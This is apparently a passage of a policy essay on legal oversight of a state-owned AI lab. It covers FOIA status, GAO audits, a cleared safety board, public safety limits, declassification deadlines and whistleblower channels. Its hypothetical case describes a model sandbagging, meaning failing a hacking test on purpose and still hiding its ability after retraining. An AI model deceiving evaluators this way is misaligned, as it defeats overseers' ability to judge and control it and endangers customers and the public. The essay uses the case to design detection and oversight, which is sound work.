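A crisis would probably prompt any government-led AI project, and officials would then use whatever plan already existed. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, therefore calls for a template now, with mandatory outside audits and oversight that works even when information is classified. Existing US laws offer models for many of the template's clauses.

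The law's first clause could state that the lab is an agency under FOIA, whatever its legal form or the size of the government's stake. The law should make every safety report an agency record from the day the lab writes it, so that officials could not keep a report private by declining to read it. It would also have to require particular tests. Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will.

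GAO already has broad rights to government files, so a clause on audits would mainly fill gaps in those rights. It could give GAO's staff access to any special access programme that covers the lab, even one inside an intelligence agency, and let GAO sue for withheld files after a few days instead of 40. Congress would also have to fund AI specialists for GAO. A fixed reporting schedule, like the one for the 2008 bank rescue, would make it harder for the lab to delay an audit until the model was obsolete.

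A safety board whose members hold security clearances could resemble the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but with authority to examine the model itself and to block a release. Congress may have to choose between giving the board power to block releases and protecting its members from dismissal by the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give the sole director of a powerful agency such protection, and Congress can probably protect an advisory board more easily than one that gives orders. Either way, Congress could let members serve until the Senate confirms their successors, so that a president could not disable the board just by not nominating replacements.

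The law could also require the lab to publish its safety limits while keeping its test questions secret, much as De Mooy proposes for the current review. Nuclear regulation shows that a public limit can be precise. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An AI lab might promise to stop if a model raised novices' success at a specified laboratory task by more than ten percentage points. The lab would have to set the limit before testing and publish any change to it. Nobody yet knows with much confidence where to set such a limit, but outsiders could argue about a published number.

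Deadlines for declassification would prevent a report from staying secret for ten years by default. The law could make each safety report public a year after the lab writes it, except for details that would still help an attacker. The U.S. Congress has already set a milder rule for AI in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, which requires an unclassified report that the deputy defence secretary must publish, but allows a classified annex. For a state-owned lab, the law should also specify what belongs in the public part, or officials could put everything of interest in the annex.

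Finally, employees need a safe way to reach Congress. Employees of contractors can already report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this is hard to prove when experts disagree so much about AI risk. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. The law could also let employees approach committee staff with security clearances without first telling their agency.

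Congress would then need people who could understand the warning. Forethought suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The lab's director should also have to report serious failures directly to the committees, so that Congress does not depend on employees risking their careers to report them.

### A model that fails a test on purpose

Suppose a federal laboratory plans to release a model to government agencies and paying customers on 15 April. Its staff already use the model to write code. On 1 March two evaluators notice that it solves only 20% of a secret set of hacking tasks, although the previous model solved 35%. They train a copy on similar tasks to stop it from holding back, and the copy solves 70%, which is above the lab's limit of 50%. The model has been "sandbagging", which means doing badly on purpose when it recognises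 a test.

Under present rules, the evaluators would tell their supervisor, who would tell the director the next day. The director might order two weeks of extra training, then approve the release after the model solves 45% of the tasks even when the evaluators try to draw out its full ability. The training may have worked, or the model may have learned to hide its ability better. If the lab is in a special access programme with a reporting waiver, a few senior members of Congress would know the programme exists but might never hear about the test. One of the evaluators could go to the department's inspector general, who could get a report to Congress within about a week of judging the problem serious. Otherwise, the customers would start using the model without knowing its history.

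Suppose the founding law contains the provisions above, along with Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency procedures. One of the evaluators calls the designated colleague, who suspends all use of the model within the hour. The safety board hears about it that evening. The board has five members and needs four votes to lift the suspension, so any two members can keep it in place. Outside testers with security clearances examine the retrained model and find that it still holds back when they reword the tasks, so the board postpones the release.

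| Who learns of the failure | Under present rules | With the new provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's director | 2 March | 1 March |
| An independent safety board | There is none | 1 March |
| Congressional committees | Perhaps never, unless someone complains | By 8 March |
| GAO | If it happens to audit the tests | By 8 March, with a report by 30 April |
| Outside safety researchers | Probably not for ten years | Cleared testers by 15 March, others on 31 March |
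| Customers and the public | Probably not for ten years | 31 March, with most of the report a year later |

The public notice on 31 March could be half a page long. It would say that a model had exceeded the hacking limit, had hidden this during tests, and would not be released in April. Other developers could then check their own models for the same behaviour. Foreign spies would also learn from the notice that the laboratory had a model that was very good at hacking, but they probably suspected this already, and the notice would not help them copy the model or get past its safeguards.

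The new provisions would also have drawbacks. A false alarm would stop the staff's work for hours or days, and a disloyal employee could raise one deliberately. Nobody would have learned of the failure under either set of rules if the evaluators had not thought to train a copy.

A private lab in California could also keep this failure from the public until it released the model, although it should mention the failure in the quarterly summary of internal risks it sends to state officials. These provisions would therefore make a state-owned lab more open than the law now requires a private one to be.

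### Whether the government would obey its own rules

The main objection is that a government that writes these rules can also waive them, most easily when they are only executive policy. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs US autonomous weapons, and that it could be rescinded at any time. A president cannot repeal a statute but can still disregard it, as President Trump did when he dismissed the inspectors general in 2025.

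Statutory deadlines can slip too. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that disclosure would do serious harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed the release of thousands of records. But an independent review board had opened many others in the 1990s over the objections of the agencies that held them, and each president had to announce his delay publicly. A similar rule for AI would let voters see who was refusing to release records and for how long, though it would not guarantee their release.

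Allies could make the rules harder to break. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, proposes encrypting a model's weights and dividing them among the founding countries. Two-thirds of those countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, and each would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, so an American president could not waive these controls alone.

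The proposal's voting rules are weaker. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and major decisions, including releases, would need two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to approve a release alone. The summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The treaty also does not require anyone to publish test results, so allies could stop a dangerous release without the public learning why.

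Companies can weaken their own rules as well. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival got ahead. But a state government can fine a company that breaks the law, which it cannot easily do to a federal laboratory.

Congress can probably best enforce disclosure by withholding money. The defence act for fiscal 2026 held back part of the defence secretary's travel budget until he gave Congress unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. A founding law for an AI lab could go further and stop the money for new training runs whenever a safety report was overdue. It could also make the lab's authority expire every two years unless Congress renewed it. A president who refused to inform Congress would then need its cooperation to keep the lab. This would work only if Congress was willing to let a prized national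 project stop, and the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy almost certainly would not have been willing.
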